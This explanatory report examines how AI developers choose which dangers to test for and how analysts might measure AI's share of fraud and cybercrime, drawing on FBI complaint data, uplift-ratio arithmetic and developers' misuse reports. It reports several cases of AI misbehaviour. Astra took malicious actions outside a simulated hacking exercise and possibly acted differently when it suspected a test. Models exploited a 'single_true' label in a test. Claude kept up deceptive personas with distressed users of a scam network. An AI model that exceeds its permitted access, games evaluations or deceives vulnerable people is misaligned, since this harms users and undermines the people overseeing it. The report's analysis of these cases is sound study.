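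Anthropic publishes a test for harmful manipulation, and its result shows how difficult this is to measure. Testers ask a model to run an influence campaign by itself against simulated people. A version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic nevertheless called the result "inconclusive", because the test now seems too easy to reveal differences between strong models and because simulated people may not react as real people do.

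OpenAI stopped measuring a skill that people were already misusing, which supports the view that testing favours catastrophes. The decision also fits the view that recoverable harms should be left to monitoring. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that testers prefer harms they can count, because OpenAI had both a rating scale and known cases of misuse.

### Why nuclear weapons are a research subject

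In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked risks to its research categories. The nuclear category covers models that could significantly speed up secret work on a nuclear weapon or help someone create a radiological threat they could not have created otherwise.

OpenAI gives two main reasons. First, anyone can find basic information about nuclear weapon design, but the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified, so a company can't fully study the danger in an unclassified setting. Second, builders also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which are hard to get. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons and tests whether they do. It also planned to consult US national security officials about how to assess the risk.

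OpenAI's treatment of nuclear risk is the best evidence in its framework that measurability affects which dangers a developer tracks. A nuclear explosion could kill far more people than the framework requires for severe harm, yet OpenAI tests for nuclear risk less regularly than for hacking, partly because it can't build a good test. The evidence is not conclusive, because the physical obstacles to causing a nuclear explosion also make the danger less likely. If OpenAI had found that a chatbot could remove those obstacles, it might have kept the category and paid for a test in a classified laboratory.

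The move also shows that developers don't choose what to test only by how frightening a danger is. OpenAI demoted nuclear risk, even though nuclear war is among the most frightening disasters people can imagine. The dangers it kept are severe, and it can design tests for them without access to state secrets.

### Whether developers replace tests that are too easy

The claim that testers prefer cheap methods is harder to judge. OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls "scalable", on every model its framework covers, and it wants more of them because it now releases models more often. These tests measure proxies for dangerous abilities. OpenAI does more demanding work, such as a laboratory study with people, when a company committee asks for more evidence. Frequent releases therefore give developers a reason to rely on automated tests.

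Some of these tests now provide little new information. Astra scored above the warning level on three of the four quizzes for OpenAI's lower biological threshold. OpenAI thinks two of those three may be too easy for current models and is considering dropping them. Astra scored 56% on one virology test, while 36 human experts averaged 22%. Another high score is unlikely to change OpenAI's High rating for biology.

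But OpenAI has also dropped tests and replaced them with better ones. It retired two older hacking tests because its models did too well on them. In biology, it is retiring two tests for its Critical threshold and has introduced three based on unpublished laboratory results, which a model can't have memorised. In one of the old tests, a model had to pick out, from each group of five proteins, those that would bind to a target. The testers didn't say that only one protein in each group would bind, but some unfinished versions of the model worked this out from a label in the computer system that included "single_true".

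Anthropic is dropping a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening of synthetic DNA orders, because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory. It also sometimes skips uplift studies for models weaker than its best, since the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. Skipping them can be a sensible way to save money if the company is right about which models are weaker.

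These changes weaken the claim that testers stay with easy methods out of habit, but they don't show that the new tests are good enough. OpenAI admits that it is difficult to set a warning level for several of these tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

### What outside testers examine

Governments and specialist organisations concentrate on much the same dangers. SecureBio tested Astra on biology, and the security company Irregular tested it on hacking. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to access, and whether people could monitor its reasoning.

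The British institute based one test on recent cases in which AI models attacked public software projects while trying to solve other problems. It simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which a model seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute couldn't tell how much of this behavior occurred because Astra suspected that the exercise was a simulation.

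By September 2026, this test was a response to recorded incidents, though a few years earlier it would have looked like preparation for an imagined disaster. The categories in the table can therefore change, and some testing for loss of control addresses things that have already happened.

### Spending and unpublished tests

Nobody outside the companies knows how much money or staff time goes to each danger. OpenAI gives one partial figure. One part of its automated search for ways around Astra's hacking and biology safeguards used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or roughly 23 years for a single chip. This excludes the computing used by the attacking models, and there is no equivalent figure for fraud or self-harm. The Astra card also omits some details about safeguards because those details could help attackers.

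Work on common harms may also appear outside system cards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists the company's technical reports, includes one on a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Staff who investigate scams or remove abusive accounts may cost more than the biologists who write virology questions, but a count of tests before release would not include their work. Finding out whether common harms really get less attention would require data on each company's spending on testing and monitoring, broken down by type of harm.

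## How much of recorded fraud and cybercrime is due to AI

A developer that relies on monitoring after release to address fraud needs some way to tell how much of it AI causes. The most prominent official figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. People filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.877 billion. The report, which included a section on AI for the first time, counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

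The totals are fairly good evidence of how much online crime people report, but the 2% and 4% figures are much poorer evidence of how much AI contributes, because they depend on victims noticing that AI was used and writing it down.

### How the FBI counts AI-related complaints

The FBI's label "AI Related" means only that a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". According to Shadow AI Watch, a website about AI governance, the FBI told the technology news site The Register that it identifies these complaints from victims' statements and the keywords they use, and that the true number could be higher.

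The true share could be higher because people miss good fakes. A victim may suspect that a video of a celebrity is false, but a well-written email looks the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Victims mentioned AI in 6% of investment cases, where scammers often use fake celebrity endorsements. They mentioned it in only 0.4% of phishing cases, although writing a plausible message from a bank is one of the easiest tasks for a chatbot. These percentages may be too low, since the FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints.

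AI came up in 2.7% of complaints from people aged 17 or younger and in 1.6% of those from people aged 60 or over. Scammers may use AI more on young people, but older people may also be less likely to recognise it.

The number could also be too high. Someone who invested in a fake "AI trading" fund would probably mention AI, even if the swindler never used it. Someone who asked a chatbot whether they had been cheated, or who mistook a human impersonator for a cloned voice, would probably mention it too. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71%, so wrongly counting fake AI funds could inflate the total a good deal.

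The FBI compares that $632 million with the more than $8 billion that people lost to investment scams of all kinds, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap could also exist because most of the scammers did not use AI.

Very different amounts of AI use could produce about the same count. Suppose that when criminals don't use AI, 1% of victims mention it anyway. If criminals used AI in 30% of a million cases and 5% of those victims noticed, the FBI would count 15,000 complaints correctly and 7,000 by mistake, or 22,000 in all. If criminals used AI in only 3% of cases but 40% of those victims noticed, it would count 12,000 correctly and 9,700 by mistake, or 21,700 in all. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of complaints.

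Estimates of unreported crime don't solve this problem. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans actually lost $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's. The Federation therefore seems to have assumed that victims of AI-related fraud report it as often as other victims do, and any mistakes in the FBI's labels carry over into its AI estimate.

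The number of reports labeled as AI-related can also rise quickly. Reports with a generative AI connection to the main American hotline for child sexual exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). Many of those reports don't establish what part AI played, and they don't each represent a different victim. If the FBI's count doubles next year, one reason may be that people have learned to look for AI.

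### What different uplift ratios would mean

Since AI's share of a harm is 1 − 1/ratio, each possible uplift ratio implies a different part of the $20.877 billion that victims reported in 2025:

| Uplift ratio | Losses added by AI | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | $0.4 billion | 2% |
| 1.05 | $1.0 billion | 5% |
| 1.10 | $1.9 billion | 9% |
| 1.25 | $4.2 billion | 20% |
| 1.50 | $7.0 billion | 33% |

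The FBI's $893 million corresponds to a ratio of about 1.04 only if the FBI labelled every case correctly and none of those losses would have happened without AI. If the victims would have lost half the money anyway, the ratio is about 1.02.

Even a ratio of 1.05 adds $1 billion, slightly more than victims reported losing to romance scams in 2025. But nobody could detect a 5% effect just from a total that rose 26% in one year.

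AI can't have added more than $20.9 billion to the losses that people reported, because that is their total. Estimates of the harm from a pandemic that an amateur might start have no such limit, so even a poor estimate for fraud falls within a much narrower range.

### Other reasons losses rose

Reported losses grew by about $4.3 billion in 2025, from $16.6 billion in 2024. This rise is only coincidentally close to the $4.2 billion in the table for a ratio of 1.25. The table compares 2025 with a hypothetical 2025 without AI, whereas the rise is measured from 2024, when criminals were already using AI. AI accounts for about $0.9 billion of the rise if the ratio was 1.25 in both years, and about $2.7 billion if it went up from 1.10 to 1.25.

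Cryptocurrency may also explain some of the rise. Losses in complaints that mention it rose 22% to $11.4 billion, an increase of about $2 billion, or nearly half of the total rise. But about 74% of the AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency, so we can't treat the two as separate causes and divide the rise between them.

Cryptocurrency investment fraud was the largest source of losses, at $7.2 billion. The FBI says organised gangs in Southeast Asia carry out most of it, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour. A gang can cheat more people by opening another compound, without using AI, or by giving its existing workers a chatbot so that each can handle more conversations. The victims' complaints may look the same in both cases.

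Reporting habits also change. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while the total from all ages fell by more than a third. This is probably because a larger share of complainants gave their age, which is optional, or because the FBI changed how it recorded complaints. Criminals are unlikely to have changed their targets that much in two years.

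The FBI may also be adding to complaints by warning victims. In 2025 it warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom did not know they were being cheated. Some may then have reported losses they would otherwise have discovered later or not at all. The Consumer Federation's estimate can't show whether more victims are reporting, since it rose by 25.8%, the same as the FBI's total.

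### Comparing crimes that AI helps with crimes it doesn't

An analyst can try to separate AI from these other causes by comparing crimes that AI should help with to crimes where it should make little difference. If losses rise by 50% in the first group and 30% in the second, the analyst might credit AI with the extra 20 percentage points. That estimate is correct only if losses in both groups would have grown equally fast without AI.

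The FBI's figures for six types of crime show how hard it is to choose the groups:

| Type of crime | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change | Share of 2025 losses labelled AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $653 million | $929 million | +42% | 2.0% |
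| Government impersonation | $394 million | $798 million | +102% | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $70 million | $363 million | +417% | 3.5% |
| Credit card and check fraud | $174 million | $283 million | +63% | 0.6% |

Losses from check and credit card fraud rose by 63% and losses from business email compromise by only 3%, although AI ought to help criminals more with business email compromise. In that crime, a criminal typically poses as an executive or a supplier and gets an employee to wire money. A chatbot can imitate an executive's writing style, and a voice-cloning program can imitate the executive on the telephone. In check fraud, by contrast, thieves steal some of the checks from the mail, which the FBI warned about in January 2025.

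Taken literally, that comparison would mean that AI had prevented a great deal of fraud. With government impersonation as the exposed crime instead, it attributes an extra 39 percentage points of growth to AI. Neither result is credible, because these crimes differ in too many other ways, including the defences against them. For example, an FBI team froze $679 million of $1.16 billion in attempted thefts in 2025, and business email compromise made up most of its cases in earlier years.

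Comparing the growth of the same scam in different languages would be more informative. Before chatbots, a foreign gang could find English speakers fairly easily but might have struggled to write fluent Finnish. If the scam has since grown faster in Finnish than in English, AI is a likely reason, because changes in cryptocurrency or in the number of scam compounds should affect both languages. An analyst would need complaints from before and after chatbots became common, sorted by language and type of scam.

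### Looking for a break when a model comes out

Analysts can also look for a sudden change in crime when a model is released. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, chose 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, and studied about a year on either side of it. They used 464 million malicious internet addresses reported to AbuseIPDB, a site that tracks them, and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from a similar site called Chainabuse. They fitted this equation to each set:

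reports = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × (1 after the release, 0 before) + β₃ × time since the release + error

The coefficient β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before ChatGPT, β₂ is any immediate jump, and β₃ is any change in the trend. If reports had been rising by 2 a day, then jumped by 100 and began rising by 5 a day, β₂ would be 100 and β₃ would be 3.

Luu and Samuel present their results as evidence that generative AI is associated with malicious activity online. Their design can detect a change around a date, but other things may have changed at the same time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. The bankruptcy could have affected the number of cryptocurrency scams and how readily people reported them. The counts would also rise if more people started using the two reporting sites. Luu and Samuel note that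 a control series, meaning data that the release should not have affected, would help rule out such explanations.

The answer also depends on how one expects crime to have grown without AI. Losses from online crime reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. If they had kept growing by the same dollar amount each year, they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025. The actual figure was $1.4 billion higher, and one could attribute the difference to AI. Growth at the same percentage rate, however, would have brought losses to nearly $40 billion, and one could conclude that AI had roughly halved these losses. Three annual figures from before ChatGPT's release are too few to choose between the two trends.

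Later releases are harder to study because they come so close together. The suspension of Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026 might offer a better test, since criminals who relied on the model lost access to it and then regained it. If a type of crime fell during those 19 days and rose again afterwards, that would suggest the model had contributed to it. If nothing changed, the criminals might have switched to another model.

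### Surveys, text detectors and field trials

Victim surveys avoid some of the problems with complaints. A surveyor who asks a random sample of adults about scams will reach people who never went to the police, and can repeat the same questions each year. But the sample has to be large to measure AI's share. If 3% of adults lose money to a scam in a year and a tenth of those scams involve AI, a survey of 10,000 people will find about 300 victims but only about 30 cases with AI, and chance alone could make that 20 or 40. The survey will also miss fakes that victims don't recognize, as FBI complaints do, unless the surveyor collects the messages and recordings and has experts examine them.

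Software that detects AI-written text could check far more messages than experts can, but small errors in the software can lead to a very inaccurate estimate. Suppose a detector flags 16% of phishing emails. If it catches 80% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, AI wrote about 15% of the emails. If it wrongly flags 15% instead, AI wrote under 2%. Researchers can measure the false-alarm rate on emails from before 2022, which people almost certainly wrote, but that rate may no longer apply if people now write more like chatbots. Even an accurate share wouldn't show how many more people became victims because of AI.

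A field trial can directly measure how AI affects the success of phishing. With an employer's permission, researchers send harmless phishing emails to its staff, some written by AI and some by people, and count how many recipients click the link. If 12% click in the AI-written emails and 10% in the others, the ratio is 1.2. To have a good chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers need about 3,800 people in each group. They also have to decide who writes the human emails, because a chatbot may do much better than a careless amateur but no better than a professional.

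Such a trial covers only one way AI could increase fraud, and clicking on a link is several steps away from losing money. If AI-written emails are no more convincing than a swindler's own but cost a tenth as much to write, the trial will show a ratio of 1, but the swindler may send ten times as many. Measuring that increase would take a separate study of criminals' costs and output.

### Which parts of fraud AI reaches

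Evidence about how criminals work can show whether a large effect of AI is plausible. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) analysed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026 in nine fraud-related communities on Dread, one of the largest English-language dark web forums. They sorted the communities into six stages of fraud: technical tools, stolen data, techniques, forged identities, attacks on banks, and money laundering.

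They found that generative AI was spreading rapidly through the communities that build and share knowledge, but was still little used in the operational stages, in which criminals forge documents, exploit banks and launder the proceeds.

This could limit how much fraud AI adds. Suppose preparation takes 40% of a gang's working time and AI halves it. Each fraud then takes 20% less time, so the gang can commit 25% more of them (an uplift ratio of 1.25). Even if AI did all the preparation instantly, the ratio would be only about 1.67, because the other 60% of the work would remain. If the gang already cheats people as fast as it can launder the money, saving time on preparation may not lead to any more fraud.

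But people may discuss a tool much more or less than they use it. The operational communities are small, with 1,626 posts about laundering compared with 31,133 in the main fraud community, and experienced launderers may see no reason to share their methods. Sundriyal and colleagues found that most users contributed to only one stage, so a gang that pays others to launder its money could be using AI without anyone on the forum discussing it. The Southeast Asian compounds, which carry out much of the most expensive fraud, may not depend on an English-language forum. And most of the work in a romance scam is conversation, which a chatbot can take over.

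### The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Complaints from victims are even less useful for measuring AI's role in hacking than in fraud. In 2025 the FBI received 3,611 complaints about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Only 16 of them mentioned AI, and the losses in those 16 came to zero. A company whose files are locked usually can't tell whether the attacker used a chatbot to write the program. The FBI's ransomware loss figures also normally leave out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some companies report no loss at all.

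Security agencies have better information, because investigators can sometimes tell which tools an attacker used. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued two warnings in November 2026. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency's head, Richard Horne, saw a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in attacks. He reasoned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale. Software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

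Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agents with software that security testers had designed for practice attacks. The NCSC said that, of these programs, Artex was receiving the most attention.

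The two statements are compatible. Attackers may have started using AI agents against old, well-known weaknesses before they exploited many of the newly discovered ones. New evidence may also have reached the NCSC during those three weeks.

The NCSC said attacks had become faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale, mainly because the attack software was widely available and people could combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But none of the weaknesses were new, and the tools gave attackers "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise says it is "highly likely" that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient, and unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. By this account, the autumn attacks were an amplified harm, although lower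 costs may also lead criminals to attack small organisations that were not worth attacking before.

The number of AI-assisted attacks can rise without an equal rise in total attacks. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a month, 50 of them with AI. If they then carry out 200 with AI and 850 without it, AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled, but the total has risen by only 5%, because most of the additional AI-assisted attacks would have happened without AI anyway. If the number without AI stays at 950, the total rises by 15%. An agency that wants to know how much harm AI adds therefore has to count attacks made without AI as carefully as those made with it.

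## What developers' misuse reports show and leave out

When Anthropic or OpenAI finds someone using its models for a crime, the company's investigators can read the requests and often work out the plan, but they rarely learn how much the victims lost. The companies' published reports are good evidence that criminals use AI in particular ways, but much weaker evidence of how common this is or how much harm it adds. Police can count the victims of a fraud, but they usually can't see which tools the swindler used.

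### How a case comes to be published

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company's investigators work. They learn of suspicious activity from detection software, the staff who enforce the company's rules, outside partners and public sources. They review what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, identify the user. They then ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the safeguards, and share some findings with governments, other companies and the public.

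Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation. Because Anthropic chose the "most notable and novel" cases it had found, the report resembles a collection of medical case reports about patients with unusual reactions to a drug. Case reports can establish that a reaction happens, but to learn how often, researchers also need to know how many people took the drug.

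Developers have to infer much of what happens outside their own systems. One group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, then test-fired a rocket. Anthropic thinks the test failed, because within hours the group asked Claude why. If the rocket had worked, the group might have had no reason to mention the test to Claude.

In the same report, Anthropic describes uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and judges it by speed, scale and depth (roughly, how far an attacker gets into a target). Its investigators found that in one breach of a software company, only hours passed between the attacker first getting in and stealing data in bulk. They also judged that individual attackers had run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. These are informed opinions, but Anthropic doesn't compare the breach with a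 similar one carried out without AI, or put a number on the difference.

### A network of fake dating apps

The fraud chapter describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but Claude played about three-quarters of the people on it. Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026.

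After a limited number of messages, users had to pay for more with coins bought in the app. The studio instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Its software also generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users were becoming suspicious.

The other quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They made the apps seem genuine by doing things Claude couldn't, such as appearing live on video. They also used AI, choosing from three replies suggested by a smaller model from another company.

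Some users told the personas that they were seriously ill or in acute distress. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the harm, but the model stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio was using. Anthropic gives no figure for how much money users lost.

Calculating the uplift ratio requires knowing how many people the studio would have cheated without AI. Removing the AI personas and changing nothing else would leave a quarter of the profiles, which suggests a ratio of about 4. But the studio would probably have replaced some of them with paid writers. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. If one person can write 1,000 a day, matching that output would take about 170 people. At $20 a day each, they would cost about $48,000 for the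 two weeks, or just under $2 for each person contacted.

If users spent much more than $2 each, the studio could have made a profit without AI, and the ratio might be close to 1. If it couldn't have found 170 people to write fluent English for that wage, the ratio could be 4 or more. Without this app, some victims might have lost money to a different fake dating app.

The number of people contacted is a poor guide to the harm. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in a month, using software built with American AI models. At that rate, one worker would target about as many people in two weeks as the 25,000 Anthropic counted for the whole dating network. But Anthropic counted people who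 had conversations with the personas, while many of Koorimannil's targets may never have answered, and neither figure shows how many people paid.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer to a dataset. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The paper compares what each account did with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' techniques, and records 13,873 matches.

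Anthropic used the same method for every account, so it can give proportions. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to write malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a network they had broken into. Skill made little difference to the range of techniques. According to Anthropic's summary of the same work, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI now does technical work that attackers once had to do themselves. That is plausible, but the analysis doesn't compare these users with similar hackers working without AI.

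Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for how threatening the person was, how much the model contributed, and how much damage the person did or could have done. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the score zero. Under the additive method, someone who has written working malware but has no known victim still gets points. This is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but average scores can rise without any increase in harm.

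The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers have begun using AI for riskier work. They point out that use of Claude to find user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk attackers and 1,000 riskier ones used Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 200 of the low-risk attackers in each half, but 100 of the riskier ones in the first half and 250 in the second, the riskier share of the accounts it caught would rise from 33% to 56% even though the attackers had not changed.

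The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose accounts that investigators had enough detail on to identify the techniques used, which probably favours heavy users of Claude. Four-fifths used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can leave a long record of actions. Someone who asked for a single phishing email would leave much less to classify. The analysis doesn't give the total number of banned accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the 832 are most of them or a small fraction.

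### Reports by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI has begun to separate what people did with AI from what they did without it. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes an operation that promoted a supposed institute of experts. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts, but the articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copied from other publications. It placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence campaigns in six categories by how far they spread.

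A high rating for a campaign doesn't mean that AI contributed much to it. OpenAI described a Russian campaign in Latin America in its October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says it was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted. Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior. Much of the material they published seems to have been original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators also said that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they were reporting to a superior and had a reason to exaggerate their success.

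OpenAI knows less about the results of fraud. In July it reported on a group of scammers in the Cambodian border town of Poipet. The group ran romance, investment and fake police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. They used ChatGPT to invent identities, translate messages to victims and draft notices to their own staff. OpenAI doesn't know the total losses, although some of the scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, according to IT之家's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026).

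Google can also see some attacks from the victim's side. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on activity on Google's Gemini models and on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for the organisations affected. Alongside the report, Google announced that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit that it believes was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. If so, the case is good evidence of what attackers can now do, but there may have been no harm to count.

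In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team described a method of stealing data and delivering malware that it called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic reported in September that a Russian espionage group had used this method against hotel guests and had used Claude in every part of its operations. Microsoft's findings give some independent support to Anthropic's description of the attacks, but the evidence for Claude's role comes from Anthropic's own records.

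### From attempted misuse to published cases

The number of cases a developer publishes depends on four things:

published cases = attempts × share on that developer's models × chance of detection × chance of publication

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to misuse AI in a year, and 30% of those attempts use one developer's models. If the developer detects 20% of the attempts on its models and publishes 5% of those it detects, the public will learn of 3 cases (1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05). The table shows what happens the following year if one or two of these numbers change.

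| Change in the following year | Attempts | Share on the developer's models | Chance of detection | Chance of publication | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Misuse doubles | 2,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Detection improves | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 6 |
| The developer publishes more | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Misuse doubles, but half of it moves to other models | 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 3 |

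If the number of cases in a developer's misuse reports rises from three to six, readers can't tell whether misuse has doubled or the developer has become better at finding it. Misuse could also increase greatly while the number of reported cases stays the same. For example, a company that always publishes its ten most interesting cases will report ten however much misuse there is.

Some cases are also more likely to be detected or published than others. A network with thousands of personas is easier to notice than one person with five, and an unusual crime is more likely to be published than an ordinary one. Published cases will therefore tend to be larger and stranger than typical misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the 832 accounts, describes an opposite bias. The most capable attackers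 may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using other companies' models or open ones, and the data would then understate what they do.

Adding up several companies' reports wouldn't give a reliable count of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks since February 2024, but there is no figure for how many the company missed. Its February 2026 report of the same title notes that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. The dating-app studio used models from several providers, so if each had published the case, a simple total would have counted it several times.

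### Incentives and outside checks

Developers also have commercial and political reasons to publish some cases and leave out others. In its chapter on distillation, Anthropic accuses competitors of copying its models, and says that one of them, Alibaba, used more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Anthropic can count these exchanges exactly because they passed through its own systems, whereas it can't see how much money a fraud victim lost. But it has a direct interest in stopping the copying and in persuading governments that the copying is dangerous.

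OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert campaign from China against building data centres in the United States. OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if people associate opposition to them with a foreign government. That doesn't make the case false, but outsiders have reason to ask how OpenAI chose it for the report.

A report can also embarrass a company, since every case involves criminals using its product. Anthropic's admission that Claude stayed in character with distressed users is more credible because it is unflattering. A company that looks harder for fraud will find more of it and may appear to have a worse problem than a competitor that doesn't look. Watchdogs told Kinetz that American technology companies could do more to prevent scams but lack the legal, regulatory and business incentives.

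Outsiders can check parts of these accounts. The tip that led OpenAI to the scammers in Poipet came from WhatsApp, and Koorimannil's records gave journalists evidence from inside a scam centre. The telecommunications company Verizon included some of the findings on the 832 accounts in its annual data breach report. According to Mishcon de Reya, Verizon also found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting software flaws, up from 20% a year earlier. This fits Anthropic's view that hacking is changing, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

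Some sources that seem to confirm developers' reports independently are based on those reports. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, uses OpenAI's report as the basis for its entry on influence campaigns by groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel. A researcher who counted the two as separate evidence would count the same investigation twice.

### What standard reporting would fix

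Each developer currently chooses its own format. A standard report, published every quarter, could give these facts for each type of harm:

- how many accounts the developer checked, investigated and banned
- how it found each case, and whether its detection methods had changed
- what the people involved did with AI and what they did without it
- known victims and losses, or a statement that these are unknown
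- a case number shared between companies, so that nobody counts an operation twice

The totals would supply the missing denominators. A developer could also keep running an old version of its detection software alongside the new one to separate a rise in misuse from better detection. If the old version found 100 fraudulent accounts last year and 150 this year among a similar number of users, improved software couldn't explain the increase, although criminals might have become easier or harder to spot.

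Developers could estimate how much misuse they miss by adapting a method for counting fish. Ecologists catch, mark and release some fish, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose a developer's software finds 100 fraudulent accounts, and outside tips lead to 50, including 10 that the software also found. The software found 20% of the accounts identified through tips, so its 100 accounts are probably about 20% of the total, which would be about 500. If both methods tend to find the same obvious cases, the true number is higher.

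A standard format wouldn't by itself show what criminals would have done without AI, but developers could look for evidence by following some cases after a ban. If the dating apps lost most of their activity when Anthropic cut off the studio, and took months to recover, Claude was probably hard to replace. If they were as busy as before within a week, the studio had either found another model or hired people to do the work.

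## Misuse of downloadable models that no developer can see

Even a standard format for misuse reports would leave out people who run a model on their own computers. A scammer's requests to Claude or ChatGPT pass through the developer's machines, where software can flag them and investigators may be able to read them later. If the scammer instead runs a downloaded open-weight model, the requests stay on the scammer's own hardware, so the developer has no log to search and no account to ban.

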